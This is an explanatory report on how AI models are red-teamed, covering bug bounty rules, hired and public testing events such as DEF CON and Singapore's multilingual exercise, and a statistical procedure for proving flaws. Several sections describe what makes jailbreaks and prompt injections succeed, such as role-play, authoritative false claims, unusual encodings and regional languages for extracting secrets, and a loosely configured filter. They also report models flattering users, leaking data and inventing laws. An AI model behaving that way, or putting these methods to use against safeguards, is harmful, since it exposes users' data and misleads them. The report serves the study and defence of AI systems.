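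There are practical reasons for leaving content out. A reviewer can check fairly quickly whether an attack exposes private files, but checking a claim that a model is biased may require hundreds of examples and a judgement about what counts as bias. Paying for volume can also produce poor work. Singh and colleagues report that Anthropic's paid crowdworkers worked faster by filling in templates, asking for an insult about one group after another with little thought about whether the attacks were useful.

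Even for security flaws, a programme has to decide how reliably an attack must work. OpenAI requires a prompt injection against someone's AI agent to succeed at least half the time. This rule spares reviewers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 30 percent of the time, even though a criminal who sent it to a thousand people could expect to hijack about 300 of their agents.

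Google appears to judge reports by the damage a flaw can do. It excludes prompt injections as such, but Infosecurity Magazine lists "rogue actions" and the removal of sensitive data among the problems that qualify. Someone who used hidden text to make an assistant send out private documents might therefore have a good claim, but would presumably get nothing for making a chatbot say something silly.

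Microsoft now pays more for imperfect reports. Under its December 2024 terms, it offered $8,000 for a complete report of the most serious flaws that let someone infer hidden information, but only $800 for an incomplete one. By May 2026, the lowest-quality eligible report of the same flaw earned $2,000. This should help people who notice a problem but lack the skill to document it fully. Microsoft's terms for office software are less generous, covering only the two highest levels of severity in this category.

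Companies sometimes let outsiders test a product before its release, giving them some of the access that employees have. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for defeating an unreleased safeguard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The programmes for biological jailbreaks are also the most secretive. Participants in Anthropic's must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely without owing them anything further. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message in its contest.

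Keeping a jailbreak secret is easy to defend while it still works, but harder once the company has fixed it. The old technique might still work on another company's model, which is a reason to keep it from the public but also to tell that company. Anthropic's security policy leaves researchers free to report similar flaws elsewhere, but the published rules of its biological programme contain no such exception.

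The security policy is more open in other respects. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. The policy itself sets no deadline for that confirmation. An open-ended wait puts less pressure on the company than an agreed publication date would.

### What hired testers hear back

The best account of how hired testers experience these arrangements is a study by Singh and colleagues, a joint project of ARVA and Data & Society. They conducted 26 interviews, mostly between August and December 2023, with people from industry, government, universities and nonprofits, and with participants in public tests. They also observed three public events: the one at DEF CON, an expert test of election misinformation in January 2024, and an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024.

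Researchers found that companies rarely told hired testers what they had done about the problems the testers reported. One academic recalled developers saying they might use the group's prompts to update their safety filters. A change to the content policy also seemed possible, but the academic could not tell whether either had resulted from the testing.

Testers who get no feedback from a company can't check a fix or point out that it missed part of the problem. They also have a harder time learning which kinds of testing are useful. The lack of feedback doesn't prove that the company ignored their findings.

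Non-disclosure agreements could also keep a company from learning about flaws. Hired testers often chose not to tell the company about a safety issue because they feared that the agreement would then stop them from discussing it publicly.

The evidence on feedback is thin. The study does not quantify "rarely", and only a handful of the 26 interviewees had worked as hired testers. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and interviewees' referrals, and they acknowledge that the sample was not meant to be statistically representative. The interviews also predate the 2026 bounty terms. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep reporters informed, which partly addresses the complaint about feedback.

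ARVA also has a stake in the question. Three of the study's seven authors belonged to it, and it had been a community partner in the DEF CON event they studied. ARVA promotes testing by outsiders, so evidence that companies withhold information from their hired testers supports its case. But the authors also included views that don't help ARVA's position. One expert on AI governance complained that companies were recruiting people "off the street" with no relevant expertise, and asked why anyone should trust their results.

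One interviewee suggested that governments and charitable foundations should pay for some red-teaming, so that testers would not depend on the company they were assessing. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but testers would still have to negotiate with the company for access to unreleased models.

### Is red-teaming aimed at the right thing?

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), co-written by two of ARVA's leaders, makes a broader objection that applies to much of the testing by outsiders as well as by companies. It argues that testers concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the wider system of software, people and institutions around them. Military planners developed red-teaming to challenge a plan's assumptions before acting on it. According to the paper, red-teaming in AI has largely become a search for bad outputs from a finished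 product.

They want red teams to question a system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. In the earlier example of an email assistant that a stranger could trick into forwarding private mail, a conventional test would try various hidden instructions on the model. A team following this advice would start at inception by asking whether the assistant needed to forward mail at all. At the design stage, it might ask whether the user should approve each message first. During development, it would check the outside code that the assistant relied on, and after launch it would check whether anyone was watching for changes in the assistant's behaviour. When the company retired the product, the team would ask what happened to the stored mail.

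This approach can remove a whole class of flaws, since an assistant that cannot forward mail won't forward it to a stranger. But the paper is a proposal, and Majumdar and colleagues didn't run a trial to see whether their method finds more flaws than ordinary testing. They also concede that practices from computer security may not carry over well to AI. Most of the early stages take place inside the company, where a community group could take part only by invitation. If Majumdar and colleagues are right about what red-teaming should cover, that would strengthen the case for in-house work, or at least for involving outsiders much sooner.

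The criticism also applies to some kinds of testing more than others. The OpenAI and Google bounties now pay for reports of harmful actions by agents, which depend on both the model and the tools and accounts connected to it. ARVA's own database, however, consists mainly of automated tests of individual models.

Research from outside ARVA supports part of the argument. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. They concluded that the practitioners' idea of risk tended to leave out where people use a model, the type of interaction, and who the user is. A collection of single prompts would miss cases where a model handles each message acceptably but does harm over the whole conversation.

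Feffer and colleagues doubt that red-teaming can show a system is safe, because the term covers so many different activities. Two companies could both announce that they had red-teamed a model without having done comparable tests. Along with their six cases, the researchers surveyed 104 research papers. Some teams looked for a particular danger, while others tried to make a model misbehave in any way. The testers included specialists, crowdworkers and other language models, and their methods ranged from typing prompts by hand to corrupting training data.

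The published results included specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, in only one. Companies followed no common standard for reporting what they had fixed, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a problem had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", meaning a show of safety that offers little protection.

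Their case studies describe practice up to about 2023 and include only what the companies disclosed, so private testing may have been more rigorous than it looked. They also found that, in every case, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Red-teaming can therefore provide good evidence that a flaw exists, but failing to find one is poor evidence that a system has none. An AI practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues compared red-teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, in which a positive result means much more than a negative one.

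To make exercises easier to compare, Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers. Before starting, organisers would record the model version, the kind of threat they had in mind and how they would define success. Afterwards they would report what the work cost, who would carry out each fix and how anyone would check that it worked. Community groups could answer most of these questions too, but they would have to ask the company about fixes.

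### Which flaws each arrangement is placed to find

Company teams are best placed to find flaws that take deep access or a long investigation to uncover, such as a dangerous ability masked by a safeguard or an error in the training data. They are also the only testers who can routinely catch a problem before the public encounters it. They are less likely to pursue a flaw that threatens a launch or that their employer doesn't consider a flaw.

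Outsiders working for a bounty do well when success is easy to define and finding a way in takes ingenuity, as with hijacking agents, stealing data or writing jailbreaks that work on many questions. A company can draw on a wide range of skills this way without employing everyone who has them, but the testers will spend their time on whatever the company pays for.

Independent community testers are better at finding flaws that depend on who is using the system and what they know. A nurse may recognise bad medical advice that a security specialist would accept, and a speaker of a minority dialect may notice an insult that an English-language test would miss. An academic who audits algorithms told Singh and colleagues that experts like her were often less representative of a chatbot's users than members of the public were. Independent testers can also pursue a problem that the company has excluded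 from its bounty or would prefer not to discuss. They are weaker at measurement, since a few striking examples from a public chatbot don't establish how often it fails.

Dealing with ChatGPT's invented court decisions would have required more than one of these arrangements. OpenAI's staff were best placed to measure how often the model made up a case, but lawyers testing it independently would have been more likely to realise that a colleague might cite one in a court filing.

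## Who takes part in public testing, and what comes of it?

At public testing events, students, hobbyists, security professionals and members of particular communities look for flaws in AI models, usually for a few hours and without pay. Supporters argue that a varied crowd finds flaws that experts miss, that participants learn how AI fails, and that the events give some power to the people AI affects. The evidence is strongest for the value of testing in many languages and weakest for the claim that the events give people power.

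### The 2023 event at DEF CON

The Generative Red Team Challenge ran for two and a half days in August 2023 at DEF CON in Las Vegas. AI Village organised it with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, a group that promotes wider access to AI. People from AVID, ARVA's database project, helped from the start. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* credits Nathan Butters of AVID with helping to write the first proposals. AVID members also wrote most of the tasks for a trial in March 2023 with 30 students from Houston Community College.

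Participants tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and could queue again. They chose from 21 tasks on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, then chatted with a model without knowing which company had made it. One task was to make the model reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to make it claim a qualification it didn't have, such as a therapist's licence. Anyone who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether it earned points. The winners received a graphics card.

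The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations, according to their summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Those conversations contained over 165,000 messages (Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*). Friedler, Singh and colleagues report in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* that judges accepted about half of the submissions. People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so this doesn't mean the models failed half the time. Friedler and colleagues also report more than 1,000 submissions for each of the 21 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 17,000 conversations unless people submitted some of them more than once.

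The most successful tricks looked much like ordinary use. People asked a model to play a role or write a story, or stated something false with such authority that the model agreed. The organisers concluded that innocent users could trick a model by accident, since people tend to tell a language model about themselves and their preferences as they chat. A user could then get the answer they hoped for instead of the correct one. The organisers also found that the models usually matched the harmfulness of a request but didn't make aggressive users more extreme.

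Nobody can use the published conversations to compare the companies, because the data doesn't show which model wrote which answer. The comparison would have been unfair anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection.

Successful conversations were also shorter, averaging just under nine turns compared with just over ten overall. AI Village therefore advises organisers to limit turns in easier tasks, so that participants try many ideas instead of persisting with one. A limit would suit the credit card task, which some people solved in a single message, but not a search for harms that build up gradually.

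### Tulsa and Singapore

SeedAI flew about 220 students from 18 states to DEF CON. Black Tech Street, a group based in Tulsa's Greenwood district, brought more than 60 residents, according to Crouse (2023) in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The two groups then held the February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black neighbourhood.

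They called it "purple-teaming", a term for collaborative rather than adversarial testing. Participants looked for failures but also tried to put the models to use. In one exercise, they asked a model to help plan a business launch, including finances and marketing. Singh and colleagues describe a model that couldn't answer a participant's question about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir.

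Singapore has held two exercises for testers from across Asia. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first with Humane Intelligence in November 2024, partly because most red-teaming had focused on the West (University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024)). That exercise tested models for harmful stereotypes. The second, in January 2026, tested whether applications built on language models would leak confidential data.

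The 2026 exercise was less open than the one at DEF CON. Institutes in 14 countries each nominated five people who spoke English and a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives a total of more than 80 testers, although five from each institute would make only 70. The testers included linguists and sociologists as well as AI and security specialists. In three hours, each tester attempted seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language, trying to make each application reveal a secret phrase. Only six people completed all 14 tasks.

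The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Method | English | Regional languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wording whose purpose the application misses in one language | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spellings, characters or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Disguising the request as a technical task | 46% | 47% |

Testing only in English would have missed weaknesses in these applications. The largest gap was for unusual spellings and encodings, which worked more than twice as often in regional languages as in English. Appeals to politeness, authority or local custom worked less often in regional languages, even though local knowledge should have helped most with these appeals. The regional figures are averages for 12 languages, so they may hide large differences between languages.

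IMDA's individual examples are more striking but less reliable. One tester extracted data on the first attempt in Khmer, Cambodia's main language, but needed 58 attempts with the same question in English. In another test, the same Khmer question caused a leak in one version of an application but not in another that differed only in its secret phrase. Chance may therefore explain some of the difference between one attempt and 58.

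### Do different people find different flaws?

The best way to find out would be to give several groups the same models, tasks and time, and compare the flaws they found. The Singapore exercise didn't do this, because the same people tested in both languages. Its results are a good reason to recruit Khmer speakers to test a product in Khmer, but they don't show whether a varied group writing in English would find different flaws from a group of engineers. The DEF CON summary doesn't show this either, because it sorts its results by topic.

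A community college student at DEF CON, whom Singh and colleagues call GNAReddy, asked a model about the small Indian town she came from, and it gave only a general answer. Few other testers would have thought to ask about the town, but whether she found a flaw is debatable. A model can't have information on every small town, and a vague answer does less harm than an invented one.

A rehearsal at Howard University in July 2023 provides better evidence. The AI Village organiser who graded the submissions couldn't judge several of them because he lacked the cultural background. Some participants had evidently raised problems that an experienced organiser could not have found himself. An event with varied testers therefore needs varied judges too, and the rehearsal already needed about one grader for every five people.

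Organisers can also lose the benefit of a varied crowd by giving everyone the same list of tasks. Friedler and colleagues point out that the fixed tasks at DEF CON prevented participants from discovering entirely new kinds of flaw. Some participants felt the exercise therefore didn't count as red-teaming. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that testers tend to fall back on a list of known risks even when organisers encourage them to look beyond it.

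Fixed tasks make sure that somebody tests each known risk, and their results are easier to judge. An organiser could set fixed tasks for part of a session and leave the rest open, which would show whether people found anything the fixed tasks didn't cover.

### What do participants learn?

Gavin, a practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues, thought the events taught people to be sceptical, because participants discover that they can get a model to produce almost any output and conclude that perhaps they shouldn't trust it. GNAReddy said that many of her fellow students planned to work on generative AI when they returned to college. Amari, another student, valued being around knowledgeable people and wanted more of the Black community to have the same opportunity.

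These interviews show that some people found the events worthwhile, but not whether anyone used chatbots more carefully afterwards. People who agree to an interview may also be more enthusiastic than those who don't. Organisers could learn more by asking participants to spot errors in chatbot answers before the event and again a month later.

Beginners may also learn less than experienced participants. At the Greenwood event, a participant who chose the name Whistledown estimated that most people in the room were at "level zero to level one" and said the amount of information could overwhelm them. Whistledown compared it to giving caviar to a baby, who should start with milk. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes the same problem in a contest for more than 200 players, where about a third solved everything and many solved very little.

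The Singapore organisers gave participants a training session first, with a practice application that became harder to trick at each level. This might have helped in Greenwood, where many people were new to the technology. But training teaches everyone the same methods, so organisers who want unexpected findings might let beginners explore a model before showing them how experts attack it.

### Do the events shift power?

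Zuri, another community college student at DEF CON, saw the event as a chance to change who has power over AI. But Zuri worried that companies were "just harvesting data" and that people might take part without understanding what they were giving away. Zuri thought participants' information was worth far more to the companies than their feedback.

Zuri had reason to worry. The organisers released the conversations as a dataset and suggested that AI companies use it to measure how often their models refuse requests or produce toxic text. Independent researchers could also benefit from the dataset. After sign-up problems on the first day, a change to the contest platform accidentally put participants' email addresses and passwords in the organisers' security logs. AI Village says that it promptly removed the passwords and that Scale AI, which built the platform, gave assurances that it had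 cleaned its own logs.

Organisers could reduce these risks by telling people beforehand who will receive their conversations and why, and by asking them to invent any personal details. They could also let people take part without adding their conversations to the dataset.

The organisers of the DEF CON event depended heavily on the companies. The companies lost interest after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a wave of bad publicity, and by the end of January the organisers had decided to cancel. The companies returned after a successful trial and support from the White House. The final terms kept the models' makers anonymous during the contest and delayed disclosure of the findings for six months. Employees of Cohere and Google helped write the report on the results, and the companies saw it before publication, though its authors say their analysis was independent.

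Participants also had no say in what the companies built. Singh and colleagues criticise public events for asking people to test only finished systems, and compare this to having people flag offensive posts on social media. In both cases, a person can object to a single output or post, but a complicated concern gets reduced to a label in a dataset. For example, someone who thinks a hospital should not use a chatbot to speak to patients can't make that point by tricking the chatbot into revealing a password.

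AI developers could reply that a model is never finished and that testers' conversations can help improve the next one, but the developer still decides which findings to use. One AI governance expert, who had helped organise a public event, told Singh and colleagues that most people don't want to be involved in design details and just want protection. That may be true, but people can care about whether and where an AI system is used without wanting to discuss how to train it.

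Participants may have more influence through government. Crouse reports that the DEF CON findings went to the White House science office and to members of Congress interested in AI. This gave officials evidence that didn't come only from the companies, but participants still relied on others to act on it.

### Unpaid work

If each of the 2,244 people at DEF CON used one full session, they gave about 1,870 hours of work, most of it for no reward except the experience. Many were probably happy to do so, but unpaid work is harder to defend when organisers recruit people because they belong to a group that AI might harm. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues warn in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative. Caroline, an artist and researcher who works on online gender-based violence, told Singh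 and colleagues that civil society groups in her field often receive requests to test AI systems.

Prizes are the most common form of payment, but they reward only a few people. The security company Gray Swan (2025) offered $171,800 in a month-long online contest that it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to do something harmful, and about 62,000 succeeded. The prizes averaged less than $3 per success and about ten cents per attempt. DEF CON's 2024 event paid $7,400 for flaw reports, according to McGregor and colleagues.

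A flat fee would be fairer to beginners, who are unlikely to win a prize. Paying every participant in the 2023 event $50 for one session would have cost about $112,000, less than Gray Swan's prize fund. Community groups might struggle to raise that much, but the eight companies whose models the public tested could have afforded it. The companies would need to pay through the organisers and set no conditions on what participants could say, so that participants wouldn't face the same restrictions as hired testers.

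Organisers with little money can still cover participants' travel and meals, credit them by name if they want it, and tell them what happened to their findings. They can also ask less of participants, who don't need to produce a dataset if the event is mainly educational.

### Distressing material

Testers sometimes see disturbing material without looking for it. In a test before DEF CON, someone told an open-source model "My kids are 3, 5, and 6", and it produced a detailed story about a child's kidnapping. The organisers had planned to test image generators, but dropped them because images have a stronger psychological effect than text. They also avoided topics likely to upset people and had a therapist on call.

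Nobody asked to see the therapist, so AI Village concluded that distress was not a concern with commercial text models. Gillespie and colleagues, all from Microsoft Research, disagree with this reasoning. People who need help may not ask for it because they feel ashamed or don't know it is available. A short anonymous survey a week later would be a better check, since some people may not feel upset until they get home.

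Gillespie and colleagues draw on research into content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder after repeatedly viewing violent or abusive posts for social media companies. Red-teamers also have to imagine the harm themselves, for example by writing as a racist or a sex trafficker would, which can leave them feeling guilty even when they know it is for a good purpose. But there is little direct research on red-teamers, and a volunteer who spends 50 minutes trying to extract a credit card number faces much less risk than a moderator who views abuse every day. The risk is probably greater for people who test often or who test for a harm they have suffered.

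The protections Gillespie and colleagues discuss include warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to stop. Volunteers get only the protections that organisers choose to provide, so organisers should decide on them before recruiting anyone. In a contest, participants also have to be able to stop without losing points, or they may carry on when they shouldn't. Avoiding upsetting topics is safer for participants, but it leaves some serious harms untested. Small groups of trained, paid testers who can talk to one another afterwards are better suited to testing those harms, since research on moderators suggests that support from colleagues is among the most effective protections.

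## How can a real flaw be told from an expected mistake?

Language models get some answers wrong, so one bad answer may only mean that a model is performing as well as its developer said it would. To prove a flaw, a reporter usually has to show that failures happen more often than the developer led people to expect, or that they affect a use the developer claimed to support. Coordinated flaw disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a procedure for making and judging that argument. AI Village tried most of it at that year's DEF CON. Security hackers with no background in statistics learned within a weekend to prove flaws, but the trial barely tested the independent appeal panel, which is the proposal's biggest departure from ordinary practice.

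### The procedure

The developer must first publish a card for the whole system that states its intent and scope. Cattell and colleagues want the intent section to include measures precise enough for an outsider to check. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects malware, allows it to wrongly flag one harmless file in a thousand and miss one malicious file in ten for each large customer. Such a customer has therefore found a flaw if the program misses three malicious files in ten, but not if it misses a single virus. The scope section mainly lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

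A report then goes through these steps:

1. The reporter submits a sample of inputs with the outputs that the model should not have produced, and explains how they contradict the card. One example is enough to submit. The reporter also states whether the problem looks like a one-off error or a systematic one.
2. The developer checks that the sample matches the description. This is triage. If someone alleges racist insults and the outputs contain none, the developer rejects the report on technical grounds.
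3. The developer reviews the substance. It can decide that the behaviour is out of scope or consistent with the system's intent, reject the report as statistically weak, or ask for more data.
4. If the developer rejects the report for any reason, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.
5. If the report succeeds, the developer keeps the sample and a program reruns it periodically on later versions.

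The developer is often the only party able to verify a flaw, but Cattell and colleagues think it shouldn't be the only judge, so they want a panel to settle disputes. For example, a developer might hold private usage data showing that the reporter's sample was unrepresentative. The panel could examine the data in confidence and avoid a public fight. If the data didn't refute the report, the panel would recognise the flaw and the developer would have to start work on it. They expect most reports to be settled without the panel, as in software security.

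Some appeals would depend more on judgement than on data. A hiring model's results will never match the population exactly, so on a strict reading any gap violates a promise of no demographic bias. The panel might still decline to recognise a gap as a flaw if it is normal for the industry. The developer of a moderation model might promise that it treats political groups equally and removes abusive posts. If one group posts far more abuse than another, the model can't do both, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

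Cattell and colleagues suggest that developers add reported samples to their training data as well as their test data. A model trained on those samples could pass the automatic re-check and still fail on slightly different samples. Developers would need to keep some samples out of training, or write new ones, for the re-check to give much evidence that the flaw is fixed.

The last part of the proposal covers uses the developer never listed. Once a use passes a threshold, such as a percentage of users, the developer adds it to the card at a regular review, and people can then report flaws in it. The panel can also consider a report about a common use that isn't on the card yet, and recommend a change to the card, a temporary fix or a public warning. ChatGPT's invented court decisions could have become reportable once enough lawyers were using it for research, whatever OpenAI had said it was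 for. But Cattell and colleagues leave the threshold blank, and usually only the developer knows how many people use a model for a given purpose.

### Eight failures in 200

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about refunds, and its developer states in the card that it will invent a rule in at most 1 percent of answers. A reporter sends 200 questions and finds invented rules in eight of the answers. At the promised rate, about two failures are expected. Three or four could easily be bad luck. To find the chance of eight or more, add up the chances of getting zero to seven failures and subtract the total from one:

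P(8 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k), for k = 0 to 7, which is about 0.001

If the developer's figure were right, a result this bad would turn up in about one of every 1,000 samples of 200 questions. The chatbot probably fails more often than the developer promised.

Suppose the reporter actually sent 1,000 questions, kept all eight failures and threw away 800 of the good answers. At a rate of 1 percent, 1,000 questions should produce about ten failures, so the chatbot did slightly better than promised and the report doesn't show a flaw. The reporter would submit the same 200 questions and answers in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs a log of everything the reporter sent.

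People can select failures without meaning to deceive anyone, since someone playing with a chatbot tends to save only the strange answers. Failures are also easy to find. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, which the judges wrote during the DEF CON trial, points out that a system that behaves properly 99 percent of the time will fail about once in 100 tries. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, add that a widely used model with that record would produce billions of toxic answers. If each one counted as a separate vulnerability, the developer might have to disclose billions of prompts that fail for the same reason.

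The software at DEF CON recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures and present them as typical. According to McGregor and colleagues, spot checks exposed several reports whose arguments didn't fit their own data. But even a complete log covers only one system. Anyone can download the model, so someone could have rehearsed on a private copy and then sent the event's servers only the prompts that had worked. A stronger check is for the judges to write 200 new questions by the reporter's method and run them. They should see about eight failures again if the true failure rate is 4 percent, but only about two if the reporter picked out failures from a model that fails 1 percent of the time.

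### Other ways to get the count wrong

**The questions may be unusual.** The developer's promise covers the questions that customers normally ask. If the reporter deliberately wrote confusing ones, a failure rate of 4 percent doesn't contradict the promise. The reporter could make a narrower claim, for example that the chatbot invents rules in 4 percent of answers about damaged goods, and ask the developer to add this to the card. Developers can also choose questions that favor them, by including thousands of easy ones to lower the failure rate. AI Village warned before the trial that "lying with statistics is possible on both sides" (AI Village).

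**Repeating a question adds little evidence.** Sending 20 questions ten times each produces 200 answers. But if the model gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, so this is closer to a test of 20 questions than of 200.

**Testing many groups will produce false alarms.** Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won one of the trial's two grand prizes. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer imagines a model that refuses 95 percent of toxic questions overall but only 90 percent of those about left-handed people, and asks whether its card should change. The answer depends on how many questions the reporter asked and how many groups they tested. If the model treated every group the same, about a quarter of groups tested with 20 questions each would still show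 a refusal rate of 90 percent or lower by chance. With 200 questions each, fewer than one in 100 would.

**Someone has to decide what counts as a failure.** If the shop persuades a panel that two of the eight refund answers were correct, six failures remain. The chance of getting at least six by luck is about one in 60, compared with one in 1,000 for all eight, so the evidence is much weaker. The software at DEF CON gave participants no way to label individual answers as safe or unsafe, and the automated scoring proved more confusing than useful. McGregor and colleagues consider manual labelling the most valuable feature organisers could add.

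### When one failure is enough

A single failure is sometimes enough to show a flaw. If the shop promises that its chatbot will never reveal a customer's address to a stranger, the expected number of failures is zero, and one genuine case breaks the promise whether the reporter sent ten prompts or a million. A log would still help to prove that the case was real. Testing can't prove that the chatbot will never reveal an address. If 200 attempts reveal none, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

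Gathering a larger sample of some failures would itself be harmful. Longpre and colleagues note that possessing or submitting evidence of child sexual abuse material may be illegal, even when a model generated the material, so a rule that required 200 examples would make no sense there.

Most people who get a bad answer have only that one example and no time to collect more. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that reporting systems should combine individual reports and look for patterns. For example, they argue that analysing reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by demographic group in VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, could have confirmed sooner which group the problem affected. The same method could reveal that a chatbot's failures cluster among speakers of one dialect.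 It is less suited to checking a promised failure rate, because people rarely report good answers and nobody knows how many there were.

### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024, AI Village held its second Generative Red Team event after three months of planning. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to block harmful prompts and answers. Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the developer and judged the reports.

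McGregor and colleagues count 495 participants and 200 reports, with $7,400 paid out of a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the payout at $7,850, shared among 48 people. By that count, about one in ten participants earned money.

The judges graded each report in three categories, which AI Village's *Rubric* describes as a crude version of a CVSS severity score:

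| Category | Question for the judges | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the report show a violation of the model card? | Violation: the card or the model needs to change |
| Consistency | Do published tests already cover this behaviour? | Unknown: it lies well outside them |
| Evidence | Is the dataset sound, and do its statistics support the claim? | Adequate and sound |

Judges gave higher consistency grades to new findings. A participant could dispute a published test result, but the judges would then examine the evidence more closely. For cybercrime, the main test behind the card covered only hacking, malware and ways around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A participant who chose a different kind of cybercrime would have faced less scrutiny.

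#### Why the rules changed overnight

A single successful conversation could win points at the 2023 event. In 2024, participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*. Most participants were security hackers, used to proving a software bug with one demonstration, and they took the same approach to OLMo. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the participant had produced another example of a known type of failure without showing a systematic problem.

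After half a day of judging, the panel raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, for reports that proved the model card needed to change. It also added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the card, so that newcomers who had found something real would still earn something. The judges then reviewed all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 of the small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks.

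This created a new problem, because participants could mass-produce jailbreaks. At $50 each, 200 of them would have emptied the prize pool, and the Allen Institute would have learned little from them. From the second day, jailbreaks qualified only for the $500 bounty, and only if they demonstrated a more general failure.

Dustin Farley was one of the people caught out by these changes. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he describes himself as fairly new to language models, which he had used mainly for creative projects. The judges' first feedback asked him to quote the part of the card he was disputing and compare its failure rate with the one he had observed, and suggested giving the difference as a percentage increase. For the refund chatbot, a rise from 1 percent to 4 percent would be a 300 percent increase. This is a useful measure of how serious a flaw is, but it doesn't show how likely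 the result was to occur by chance. One failure in 25 answers is also a 4 percent rate, and a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 percent will fail at least once in 25 answers about 22 percent of the time.

Farley submitted a report based on 20 prompts, each run 25 times, but the judges wanted more data. With help from the UK's AI Safety Institute, he learned to use a programming notebook, and he concluded that he needed at least 100 different prompts to make a solid case. He then showed that a simple change to the wording of malicious requests lowered the refusal rate from a nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent. The model therefore failed to refuse about three times as often as expected, and the judges added the finding to the card.

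Farley earned $2,350, including $1,000 for the greatest body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without both the early $50 payments and the stricter rule that followed. They recommend that developers pay for a limited number of single examples.

#### The loose filter

While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had set up the filter more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful prompt, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking it with a fixed refusal. OLMo could fail to follow that instruction, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants didn't know about this setup.

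Some of the failures may therefore have come from how the organisers connected the two models. They were still flaws in the system under test, but changing one setting might have fixed them without any retraining. A reporter who sees only prompts and answers can't tell whether a failure came from the connection or from one of the models. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document how the whole system performs, as Cattell and colleagues had proposed, because testing each model separately wouldn't have revealed the problem.

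#### The legal-advice report

Shea-Blymyer also started with a jailbreak, then realised that the real target was the model card. The card could be read as supporting every common use of a language model, and it didn't mention legal advice. Remembering a story about a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for research, Shea-Blymyer asked OLMo about laws that didn't exist. Asked to summarise an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", the model gave a bill number and described a purpose.

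The first version of the report contained eight prompts and statistics on how often each one worked. The judges said it had great potential but needed 20. Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more and won the grand prize for the best single report. Twenty prompts would be too few to prove a small change in a failure rate, but this report only had to show that OLMo readily gave legal advice and made up law, in a use the card appeared to allow.

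In AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the judges ranked possible approaches from easy to hard. The two easiest were choosing a hazardous use and recreating a known incident, and the winning report did a bit of both. They placed systematic ways around the filter near the hard end, but the vast majority of participants attacked the filter.

The Allen Institute's team responded by adding to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is no substitute for a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes a repeat of the Mata and Cohen cases much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because a lawyer would have to read the card first, and the new wording didn't stop OLMo from inventing laws. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, which the participants hadn't seen.

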